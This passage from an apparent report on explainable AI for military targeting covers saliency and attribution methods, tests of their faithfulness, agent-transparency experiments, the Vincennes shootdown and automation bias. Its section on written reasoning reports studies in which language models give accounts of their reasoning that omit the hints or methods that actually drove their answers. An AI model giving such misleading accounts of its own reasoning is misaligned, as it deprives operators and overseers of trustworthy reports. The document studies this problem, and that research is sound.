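The weak point is the factor in front of the integral. It is zero for any pixel that is black in both images, so that pixel gets no credit, however much the classifier relied on it. In a thermal image that shows cold objects as dark, a cold gun barrel against warm ground could be missing from the explanation. Kavak and Wachinger (*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, 2026) replaced the black image with random noise and averaged the results over several noise images. Their version ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures.

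Even a good heat map shows which part of an image the network responded to, but not which feature in that part. A bright patch over the front of a vehicle could equally mean that the network responded to a gun barrel, a headlight or mud.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which give each feature of the input a positive or negative number. They work on tables, text and images. In images, the features are usually patches of neighbouring pixels.

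LIME covers random combinations of image patches, runs the classifier on each altered image and fits a weighted sum to the results. A patch's weight in that sum is its importance.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. In an invented case, the score for "tank" is 10 with the turret and tracks both covered, 60 with only the turret visible, 40 with only the tracks visible, and 94 with both visible. Uncovering the turret first adds 50 points, and the tracks then add 34. Uncovering the tracks first adds 30, and the turret then adds 54. SHAP averages over the two orders, giving the turret 52 points and the tracks 32, which add up to the full rise of 84. With 20 patches there are over a million combinations, so the software usually tries only a sample.

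Both methods cover parts of the image, but the classifier never trained on anything like a tank with a grey square in place of its turret, so its response to such an image may reveal little about its response to real ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by calling an attribution faithful only if it predicts what happens when someone alters the input and the model was trained on inputs altered in that way.

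The numbers add up to 84, but this is weak evidence that they are true to the decision, since giving the turret and tracks 42 points each would also make 84. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to produce numbers that add up pass this test automatically.

### Counterfactuals and similar examples

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the output, such as "it would not have been flagged if it had been shorter than six metres". The software searches the inputs it is allowed to vary for the smallest change that flips the label. If the inputs are named facts, such as length, anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by changing the value and running the model again.

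A single case usually has many counterfactuals. A flagged vehicle might have avoided the flag by driving faster or by being 200 metres further east, and whoever chooses which one to show decides what the operator learns. With raw pixels, the smallest change that would alter the decision is often a speckle too faint for a person to see, so describing it would not help the operator even though it would be true of the network.

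Another approach is to retrieve similar cases. The network's inner layers turn each image into a list of numbers, and the software finds the training images whose lists are closest to the new image's list. The operator might see five labeled vehicles from the training images and notice that none looks much like the one on the road.

A search for the nearest training examples always returns some, though, even when none are close. Images can also count as similar because of their backgrounds. Shaya's radar network, which could identify most vehicles from the ground around them, might retrieve five tanks from the same field. The retrieved examples would also keep any wrong labels they had in the training data.

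### Written reasoning

A language model can take in reports and, in some versions, images. It produces text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on what came before. Developers can prompt or train it to write out intermediate steps before its answer. These steps, called a chain of thought, read like an analyst's memo. They often help the model reach the right answer, but they may leave out some of what influenced that answer.

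*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced the model's internal activity found that it worked partly from something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When they asked for its method, the model described carrying digits, as taught in school. That method also gives 95, so neither the answer nor the explanation would have made a reader suspicious.

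Barez and colleagues say that for written reasoning to be faithful, its steps must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on those steps and not on something unstated, and it must include all the important causes. They apply a fourth criterion, sound logic, less strictly, because a written account can accurately describe bad reasoning. In their hypothetical example, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe the text will look for the wrong fault.

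Researchers often overlook this risk. Barez and colleagues sampled 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and estimate that 21.7 per cent made a central claim that depends on the written steps reflecting the model's real computation. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 14 of 37 did so. The counts are approximate because the papers were sorted using a language model.

### Testing heat maps and attributions

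One way to test a heat map is to replace the trained network's settings with random ones and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, working layer by layer from the output back to the input. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it traces the score back through the network, gave almost the same picture even after every layer had been randomized. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

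Integrated Gradients fell in between. After the team randomized several blocks of layers, the correlation between the original and new credits, with their plus and minus signs included, dropped to about zero. The outline of a bird was still visible, though, so someone looking at the pictures could easily have missed the change.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95 per cent of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible-looking parts of handwritten digits.

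These checks are not conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the randomized-network test depend on the images and the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network in some way. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to detectors, which are closer to what a drone would carry.

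If several methods were all faithful, they should roughly agree, but Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often don't. On news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word at the same rank in their top 11 less than 10 per cent of the time. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over patches, but two gradient methods compared pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001. Even close agreement may be weak evidence of faithfulness, because LIME and SHAP cover up the same patches and could share the same errors.

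Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements at work. In a separate survey, 86 per cent of responses showed people either using an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

Tests of these methods also give conflicting results, so they don't settle which method to believe. A common test deletes the pixels that a heat map ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. The deleted pixels have to be replaced with something, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement, such as noise or a plausible filling-in, can change which heat-map method performs best.

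*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test, sufficiency, keeps only the features an explanation names and checks whether the model's score stays about the same. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those features and checks whether the score falls.

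For example, a classifier might give a score of 94 when either the barrel and turret or the tracks and hull are visible, and 40 otherwise. If all four are visible, an explanation naming the barrel and turret scores perfectly on sufficiency, because those two alone give 94. It scores zero on comprehensiveness, because removing them leaves the tracks and hull, which also give 94. An explanation naming the barrel and tracks scores poorly on sufficiency, because those two alone give only 40, but well on comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers the score by 54.

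Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation must determine how it is tested. An operator who wants to know whether the visible parts of a half-hidden vehicle are enough to produce the label needs a sufficiency test, while an engineer who wants to know what the enemy would have to cover with netting needs a comprehensiveness test. A manufacturer's claim to offer "faithful explanations" therefore means little unless the manufacturer names the test.

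Direct experiments on a model's internals have also given discouraging results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the scores SHAP gave 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features. In the linear version of the test, the correlation was 0.256 for the size of the effect and −0.054 for its direction, so SHAP gave a weak indication of which features mattered and almost none of whether they pushed the output up or down. Results might differ for an image classifier.

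### Testing written reasoning

Researchers can plant an influence on a language model's answer, then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept the cases in which the cue changed the model's answer to the suggested one, and had another language model judge whether the written reasoning described the cue's effect.

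DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering, described the professor's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the company's ordinary model. The models described the influence of subtler cues less often. R1's rate was 25 per cent when the cue was a black square beside the suggested answer, and every model's rate was close to zero when a user asked "Are you sure?"

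Chua and Evans suspect that models leave out the cues that influenced their answers partly because they are trained on ratings of the whole response. When they had GPT-4o grade pairs of responses, it favored the ones that didn't mention the cue. A military that trained a targeting assistant on operators' ratings of its explanations could have the same problem, because a confident explanation reads better than one that says the assistant followed a cue.

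*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports another experiment from 2025, in which Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25 per cent of the hints that changed its answers and R1 acknowledged 39 per cent. Young ran a larger test on 12 openly available models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7 per cent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and had little relation to model size.

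R1 scored 39, 59 and 74.8 per cent in three similar experiments, so no single figure of this kind can serve as a model's faithfulness rating. Young attributes the difference from Chen's result to more explicit hints, looser judging and possible updates to the model. The choice of judge alone can make a big difference, since a second automated judge put Young's overall rate at 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7.

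The differences between types of hint may be more useful. Models acknowledged a hint 79.4 per cent of the time when it came from an unauthorized look at the answer key, 53.9 per cent when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5 per cent when it was a claim about their own earlier answer. A targeting assistant would often receive hints of the last two kinds, such as an intelligence officer's hunch or a label it had assigned an hour earlier.

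An operator who saw only the models' final answers would miss most disclosures of the hint. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned it in about 87.5 per cent of their working notes but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

Images raise a further problem, because a model can mention a hint and still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested a small vision-language model on 50 scenes of coloured shapes that it had already judged correctly. When they added misleading marks to the images, the model gave the suggested wrong answer for 44 scenes, and 40 of those explanations didn't mention the marks. When they also added a misleading sentence, the model gave 49 wrong answers, but only six of the explanations mentioned neither hint. By the usual measure,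 the explanations had become more open, even though more answers were wrong. Most explanations mentioned only the sentence, and only eight of the 49 mentioned the marks.

Asking the model to set out its evidence and name any hints didn't reliably reduce its errors. On 40 scenes, the number of wrong answers that mentioned neither hint fell from six to zero, but the total number of wrong answers stayed at 39. Across 12 combinations of model and task, Rahimiakbar and colleagues found that this request increased errors in seven and reduced them in three. If an analyst had drawn a box around the wrong vehicle, a model might disclose the box and still endorse the target.

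Planted hints are artificial, and a model could pass these tests and still leave other influences out of its written reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for such influences by changing parts of ordinary requests and observing whether the model's behaviour changes. It found actions that a reader couldn't have predicted from the written reasoning, even where the reasoning contained no false statement.

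*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) replaced a model's internal trace of one reasoning step with that of a different step, and checked whether the answer changed to the one the new step implied. The steps drove the answer more often and more consistently in the more capable of two models. In the weaker model, as the tasks got harder, the steps increasingly described reasoning without driving the answer. This is some reason to expect improvement, though the evidence comes from only two models.

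Barez and colleagues would still use written reasoning for communication and monitoring, with separate checks before anyone treats it as an explanation. An operator learns something useful when a targeting assistant writes that it is relying on a week-old report, but can't conclude that the report played no part if the assistant doesn't mention it.

### Readable models or opaque ones

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to combine accuracy with explainability in its Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021 according to XAITK, an explainable-AI toolkit. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* says the program aimed to produce models that were easier to explain but still performed well, and to enable users to understand, appropriately trust and manage them. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, add that this required good interfaces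 and an understanding of the psychology of explanation. The teams worked on picking out events of interest in mixed media for intelligence analysts and on controlling autonomous systems in simulated missions.

DARPA planned to give developers a range of options across what it called the "performance-versus-explainability trade space". The phrase implies that more readable models are usually less accurate, which critics of opaque models dispute. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion piece, cites research in which readable models matched opaque ones on tabular data (rows of named facts such as speed, length and location).

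If that holds for a given decision, the case for using only readable models is strong. LIME, SHAP and similar methods only approximate the original model. Wherever the approximation differs from the model, it is wrong, and the operator can't tell where that is. A readable model avoids this problem because the model itself is the explanation. Engineers can also check a readable model before use if it is a rule-based program. Luckcuck and colleagues point to tools that check such programs exhaustively and can prove, for instance, that their decisions always respect a given rule. For a weapon that will operate unsupervised, a proof that it respects its operating limits would be far more useful than a heat map.

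A thermal image of 640 by 512 pixels contains 327,680 brightness values rather than named facts, and none of those values means anything alone. A decision tree could test whether pixel 41,207 is brighter than 0.6, and anyone could understand the test, but the result would change if a tank in the image moved a few pixels to the left. Neural networks do better because they learn their own features from many pixels, but those features rarely correspond to anything people have a word for.

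Some designs make only part of a decision readable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier built to be readable patch by patch. Its heat maps change when the network is randomized, as they should. An operator could see which patches counted towards "tank" without a separate explanation method, but not which features of a patch made it count.

Luckcuck and colleagues instead confine neural networks to narrow jobs such as recognizing objects, and leave the decisions to readable rules. In a weapon, a network would label an object "tank", and rules would check the area, the time and the permitted target types before the system proposed or started an attack. This seems the most defensible arrangement for now, because people can inspect the operating limits and only the recognition step is opaque. But if the network mistakes a tractor for a tank, the rules can't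 correct the error without other evidence.

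## What a weapon must tell an operator when it recommends a target

When a weapon recommends a target, requiring an operator's approval protects people on the road only if the operator can also refuse for a reason. An operator who sees only an outlined vehicle, the label "tank" and an Approve button has to decide on a hunch.

One way to work out what the system must tell an operator is to list the good reasons for refusing an attack, then ask what the operator would need to see to notice each one. The examples below are invented.

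| Reason to refuse | What the operator needs to know | For the drone over the road |
|---|---|---|
| It is the wrong object, or in the wrong place | The proposed target and its location | The second vehicle from the bridge, outlined on the live image and the map |
| The grounds are weak or out of date | The evidence and its age | Hull shape on the thermal camera, now; a scout's report of tanks, 50 minutes old |
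| Something doesn't fit | Evidence against | It is travelling with two cars and towing a trailer |
| There is a better option | Alternatives considered | Another pass from the south; a second vehicle further from the houses |
| A mistake is too likely | Uncertainty | It could be a tractor; no training images from this angle |
| The attack would harm too many civilians | Expected civilian harm | Four people within range of the blast 30 seconds ago; one house the camera can't see into |
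| Something important is still unknown | What was not checked | Whether friendly troops are using the road |
| Waiting would cost little | The time left, and what sets it | Six minutes until the vehicle reaches the village |

The weapon must show the operator how old each piece of evidence is. A tank moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 13 kilometres from where a scout saw it 20 minutes ago. An all-clear for civilians also goes out of date quickly, because someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers about 800 metres in ten minutes. A single "last updated" time would hide the age of older evidence, since it would normally show only when the newest item arrived. The operator also needs to know where each item came from, because an intelligence summary that merely repeats the scout's report is not a second observation.

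Operators will see evidence that a target has been misidentified only if designers plan for it. A classifier doesn't search for reports that conflict with its top label, so engineers would have to add that search or have the software list what an analyst would expect to see if the vehicle were something else, such as a tractor.

The weapon must also give the reason for any time limit. "Six minutes until the vehicle reaches the village" describes events on the ground, which the operator can weigh. "Thirty seconds until this recommendation expires" would hurry the operator even though the limit may be only a software setting.

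### Three levels of transparency

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory took on a similar problem for robots and planning software. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, started from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness. In that theory, people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together and project what will happen next. Chen and colleagues' model sets out what an agent, meaning a robot or a program that acts or plans with some independence, should show its operator at each of three levels:

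- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. For the drone, this would be the target, its location and the proposed attack.
- **Level 2** covers the agent's reasoning, including the constraints it worked within and the trade-offs between alternatives. The evidence for and against the target belongs here, along with the other options and the commander's limits.
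- **Level 3** covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain those projections are. Expected civilian harm belongs here.

What the system did not check fits less easily, because the model mostly describes what the agent took into account.

According to Chen and colleagues, more transparency about an unreliable system should lower the operator's trust in it. The aim is for operators to accept good recommendations and refuse bad ones.

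Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and the projected outcome. That might be enough for rerouting a supply robot, but it leaves out too much for a weapon. The operator would know the drone's proposed target and the predicted result, but would have no way to judge whether the vehicle was a tank. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, reported that nobody had yet tested the suggestion.

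### Testing the model

In the best-known experiment (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*), college students directed uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles defending a base. For each mission, the software proposed a preferred plan and a backup, and the student chose one. In three of the eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence message, made the preferred plan wrong.

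Every student completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The first showed only the basic plan. The second added the software's reasons, such as the speed and coverage of the vehicles, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart. The third added projections and their uncertainty, with statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

Bhaskara reports the students' accuracy with reasons and with uncertainty, as well as the improvement over the basic plan. The remaining figures in this table follow from those:

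| | Basic plan | Reasons added | Projections and uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plans accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong plans refused | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Right decisions overall | 68% | 80% | 86% |

The reasons increased the students' acceptance of good plans and their refusal of bad ones by about the same amount. The last set of information barely changed how often they accepted good plans, but raised refusals of bad ones by 14 percentage points. For a weapon, improving refusals is more valuable, because an operator is there mainly to refuse wrong recommendations. Even with all the information on the screen, the students still accepted 19 per cent of the bad plans.

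Mercado and colleagues found that the extra information didn't slow the students down or increase their workload, as measured by questionnaire and objective measures. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which reviews both experiments, a replication by Stowers and colleagues showed projections and uncertainty separately. People again decided best when they had all the information, and their workload didn't rise, but they took longer. A few extra seconds could matter much more to an operator watching a vehicle approach a village than to someone planning a patrol.

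The same review describes an experiment that complicates the case for showing the age of evidence. Participants guided a convoy of vehicles while software suggested route changes. Some saw only the suggestion, some also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and some saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. When participants knew little about the alternative route, those who saw the reason without the age accepted fewer suggestions that they should have rejected, but adding the age cancelled this benefit.

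This isn't a reason to hide the age of a weapon's evidence. The review suggests that participants may have found the time ambiguous. Fog reported an hour ago might have cleared or thickened, and the number didn't help them judge which. A targeting display could state what the age implies, for example "scout's report 50 minutes old; vehicles have since left and joined this road". The convoy experiment didn't test that kind of wording, so it's uncertain whether it would work.

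Extra detail can also fail to help. In another experiment covered by the review, participants monitored a robot that carried a squad's supplies. They understood its reasoning and anticipated its actions better when it displayed its predictions, but also showing how uncertain its information was brought no further improvement.

### How far the results carry over

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched the literature systematically and found 17 experiments that met their criteria, about half of them on military tasks. Six had people respond to a program's proposals, as in the recommending mode. For this kind of work, they judged the effect of transparency promising, with no added workload. Only two of the 17 experiments showed an increase in workload.

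Later studies mostly found the same. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) found that more transparent advice improved accuracy, decision time and perceived workload. Feedback intended to correct participants' trust in the advice did not improve accuracy. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* put the effect of transparency on accuracy in the same researchers' earlier work at 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes exceptions, including studies in which transparency made people less accurate by making them more likely to agree with the automation.

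Training can cover some of the explanation before the mission. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people did a simplified ship-navigation task with an imperfect decision aid. They followed the aid more and performed better when the instructions told them which features of the task it used. An operator who has learned in training that the drone's software ignores vehicle markings doesn't need to read it again during every engagement.

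One reason for caution about applying these findings to weapons is that in 12 of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, the participants were not experts in the task. Most were students or local volunteers. Trained operators might make better use of the information, or might have learned to skim it.

In Mercado's experiment, the software's recommendations were sometimes wrong, but as Bhaskara points out, the information supporting them was always accurate. The students could see which factors the software had weighed and notice that the commander's latest message wasn't among them. An operator reading a heat map or a language model's account of its reasoning can't count on that, because the explanation may leave out what drove the recommendation. The experiments therefore support giving operators accurate reasons, but not whatever an explanation method happens to produce.

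### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracking, data displays and missile control. People in the control room labelled a track on a screen and passed the label to the captain, who had to approve or refuse an attack. Although no software recommended the airliner as a target, the case shows what can happen when the person making that decision receives a label without the evidence for it.

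The official inquiry is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). An attached review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says that Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both civilian and military aircraft used. The plane flew towards the ship and didn't answer repeated radio warnings. The flight lasted seven minutes, and the captain had less than five to decide whether to fire.

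Shortly after take-off, a crew member announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. This was apparently based on a reply to the ship's identification signal in Mode II, a military setting that Iranian F-14s were known to use. The airliner was not transmitting in Mode II. The crew member had set the equipment to listen at the distance of the airfield, and this setting did not automatically follow the selected aircraft as it moved, so the reply may have come from a different aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label.

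The captain received correct figures for the aircraft's altitude until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the crew member reporting its position said it was descending, as an attacker might. It was actually climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Three others on watch shared the mistaken belief, though the inquiry couldn't establish whether they had reached it independently. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

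Crowe concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. The data contradicted the report that the aircraft was descending, but the captain did not learn this in time. Crowe recommended looking into a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large display, so the crew would not have to work out the trend from a series of numbers. He also wanted an officer to confirm important reports that changed just as the captain was about to fire. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays.

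A message built from the table at the start of this section might have looked like this:

> This aircraft is labelled an F-14 because of one Mode II reply, received while the equipment was set to the airfield's distance, not this aircraft's. Three facts count against that label: the aircraft is also replying in Mode III, which airliners use, it is inside a commercial air corridor, and it is climbing. Its type is not confirmed. It has not answered radio warnings.

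Crowe thought the errors were probably not decisive. Without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and he believed the captain would have had to treat it the same way. He also doubted that the altitude report settled the matter, since even a climbing aircraft at that distance could have attacked. Crowe was defending a captain under his own chain of command, and he called the altitude mistake the most puzzling of all. Still, his argument shows that, on Vincennes, uncertainty about an approaching aircraft counted as a reason to fire. A display that marks the evidence as weak can prevent an attack only if the captain is expected to respond by holding fire, or at least looking again.

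The altitude trend remains the most plausible missing cue, because it was available, accurate and quick to read. A modern system could also compare a spoken report with the sensor data and warn the captain if they disagree.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-known American software for this work is the Maven Smart System, supplied by the data company Palantir. Palantir won a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By October 2026 the Marine Corps had made it available to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

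Public accounts describe Maven's functions more fully than what an operator sees. The Russian outlet BFM.ru's *Украина стала одним из полигонов для обкатки системы Maven* describes software that gathers data from various sensors, recognizes objects, rates the threat they pose and determines which weapons could hit them. This account is second-hand and deserves some scepticism. If it is right, Maven produces a candidate target, a ranking and a proposed means of attack, which covers the first row of the table and parts of several others. It is much less clear whether an operator also sees the age of each report, the evidence against a target or a list of what the software didn't check.

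Putting everything in one system could help operators notice when sources conflict. An operator with eight screens may never notice that a drone image contradicts a scout's report, whereas software can show the two side by side on one screen. But the operator also loses the separate systems that might have exposed an error, so it becomes more important that they can trace each item back to its original sensor.

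There is little public evidence on whether the software has made targeting more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early American use of AI targeting in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, found that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The number of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed, so the increase doesn't show that the software was to blame. Still, claims of greater precision need evidence that the military has not made public.

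At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may produce targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged people as targets, describe very brief checks before approval.

### Why a dashboard may not be enough

The usual proposal is to add an explanation panel to the operator's screen. Puscas (2022) examines how well this might work in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Existing panels range from text boxes and pie charts of probabilities to interactive tools for comparing algorithms. Most make sense only to specialists in machine learning. They can also overwhelm people with detail, reinforce a mistaken idea of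 how the system works, or persuade an operator to accept a recommendation that needed further checking. In combat, reading the explanation also adds to the operator's workload.

Puscas gives the example of a screen showing an 87 per cent probability that something is a legitimate target. The operator still has to decide whether 87 is enough and work out what the other 13 per cent consists of. Showing the same estimate as "13% uncertainty" might lead to a different decision. By contrast, the statements in Mercado's experiment specified what was uncertain, such as the effect of fog on speed. An operator can act on a specific doubt, for instance by sending the drone to look at the vehicle's other side.

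A sensible display would show only the target on the live image, the strongest evidence for and against it, the civilians nearby and the time left on its first screen. The operator could reach the rest in one step. Whoever chooses the "strongest" evidence could control the decision, so testers should check that selection as carefully as they check the classifier. An operator who looks only at the first screen should still be able to catch the most common errors.

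Manufacturers may be reluctant to fill in the line for what was not checked. One expert Puscas interviewed said engineers tend to emphasize where a system works best and find it hard to be open about its weaknesses. A military buyer can deal with this by requiring the line in the contract and filling it in from its own tests.

Puscas also warns that if a system were fully transparent, the blame for an error could fall entirely on the operator, since nobody can hold software to account. A long list of unchecked items could make this worse by letting everyone else involved disclaim responsibility. The list helps the operator only if they have time to read it and someone to ask for the missing check.

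## How people respond to recommendations, confidence levels and reasons

An operator can see a system's recommendation, confidence level and reasons and still approve the wrong target. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output too little, which could lead an operator to destroy a tractor that the software misidentified as a tank. Another is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgment. This could lead an operator to destroy the tractor even if the software identified it correctly.

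*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example of aversion. It says the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected the identification. The official inquiry supports a weaker claim, that Aegis showed the correct altitude while a crew member reported a descent.

### Judge, see advice, judge again

An operator who sees the label "tank" and approves an attack may have thought it was a tank anyway. To find out what the advice changed, researchers have people judge a case alone, show them the advice and let them judge again. When the advice contradicts the first answer, there are four possible outcomes:

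| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person switches | Good use of advice | Automation bias |
| The person keeps the first answer | Algorithm aversion | Good refusal |

An experiment on how operators use advice has to include both right and wrong advice. If software is right about 75 vehicles in 100, an operator who approves everything will be right 75 times without checking anything. If a new display raises operators' scores from 65 to 70, they may have become better at spotting errors, or they may just be approving more. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong advice and act on the difference.

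This method misses errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. An operator makes this kind of error by assuming that a road is empty because the software outlined nobody on it.

### Nine countries and a random robot

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used this method with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, then received advice that was right or wrong at random. They changed 23 per cent of their answers. This figure understates the advice's influence because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them. Random advice contradicts about half of all answers, so participants may have switched in as many as 46 per cent of the rounds in which it contradicted them.

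People who knew a little about AI were the most willing to follow its advice. With other factors held constant, those with the least background in AI switched 20 per cent of the time when an AI advised them. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a little more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Less skilled people also switched more often. Those who failed all five practice rounds switched on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores.

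Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the simulated stakes much higher. Participants had to decide whether to fire a missile, after being reminded that mistakes could kill children. They first saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot then gave its own answer, which contradicted theirs at random half the time. Participants answered again and then chose whether to fire.

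| | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed with them, the online participants would have done better by tossing a coin. If someone is right 65 per cent of the time and a robot contradicts them at random, the robot is wrong in 65 per cent of their disagreements. Participants couldn't discover this because nobody told them which answers had been correct, though the robot had said it could be wrong. The robot's appearance made little difference, as online participants changed their identifications 65 per cent of the time for a machine that answered in a text box and 68 per cent for a talking humanoid.

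Participants were less willing to give up a judgment of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which suggests they took the task seriously. But Holbrook and colleagues say the task doesn't resemble real military target identification. Participants could compare the robot's answer only with their fading memory of what they had seen, whereas an operator with live video can look again.

### The West Point experiment

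Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, which trains future army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The pictures partly hid these features, and the harder pictures could hide one completely.

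The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst. Participants read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or that its testing and training were still under way. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In a control condition, participants received no advice and couldn't change their answer.

| Answers changed after advice | Cadets | Public |
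|---|---|---|
| Overall | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| From an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| From a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| High stated confidence | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Low stated confidence | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The paper's summary statistics give higher overall switching rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched about 60 per cent as often as the public.

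The cadets responded to claims about how well the adviser had been tested, while this group of the public barely did. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded reasonably to what they had read, but the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. If a manufacturer overstated how thoroughly it had tested a weapon, people who respond to such claims would be more likely to be misled than people who ignore them.

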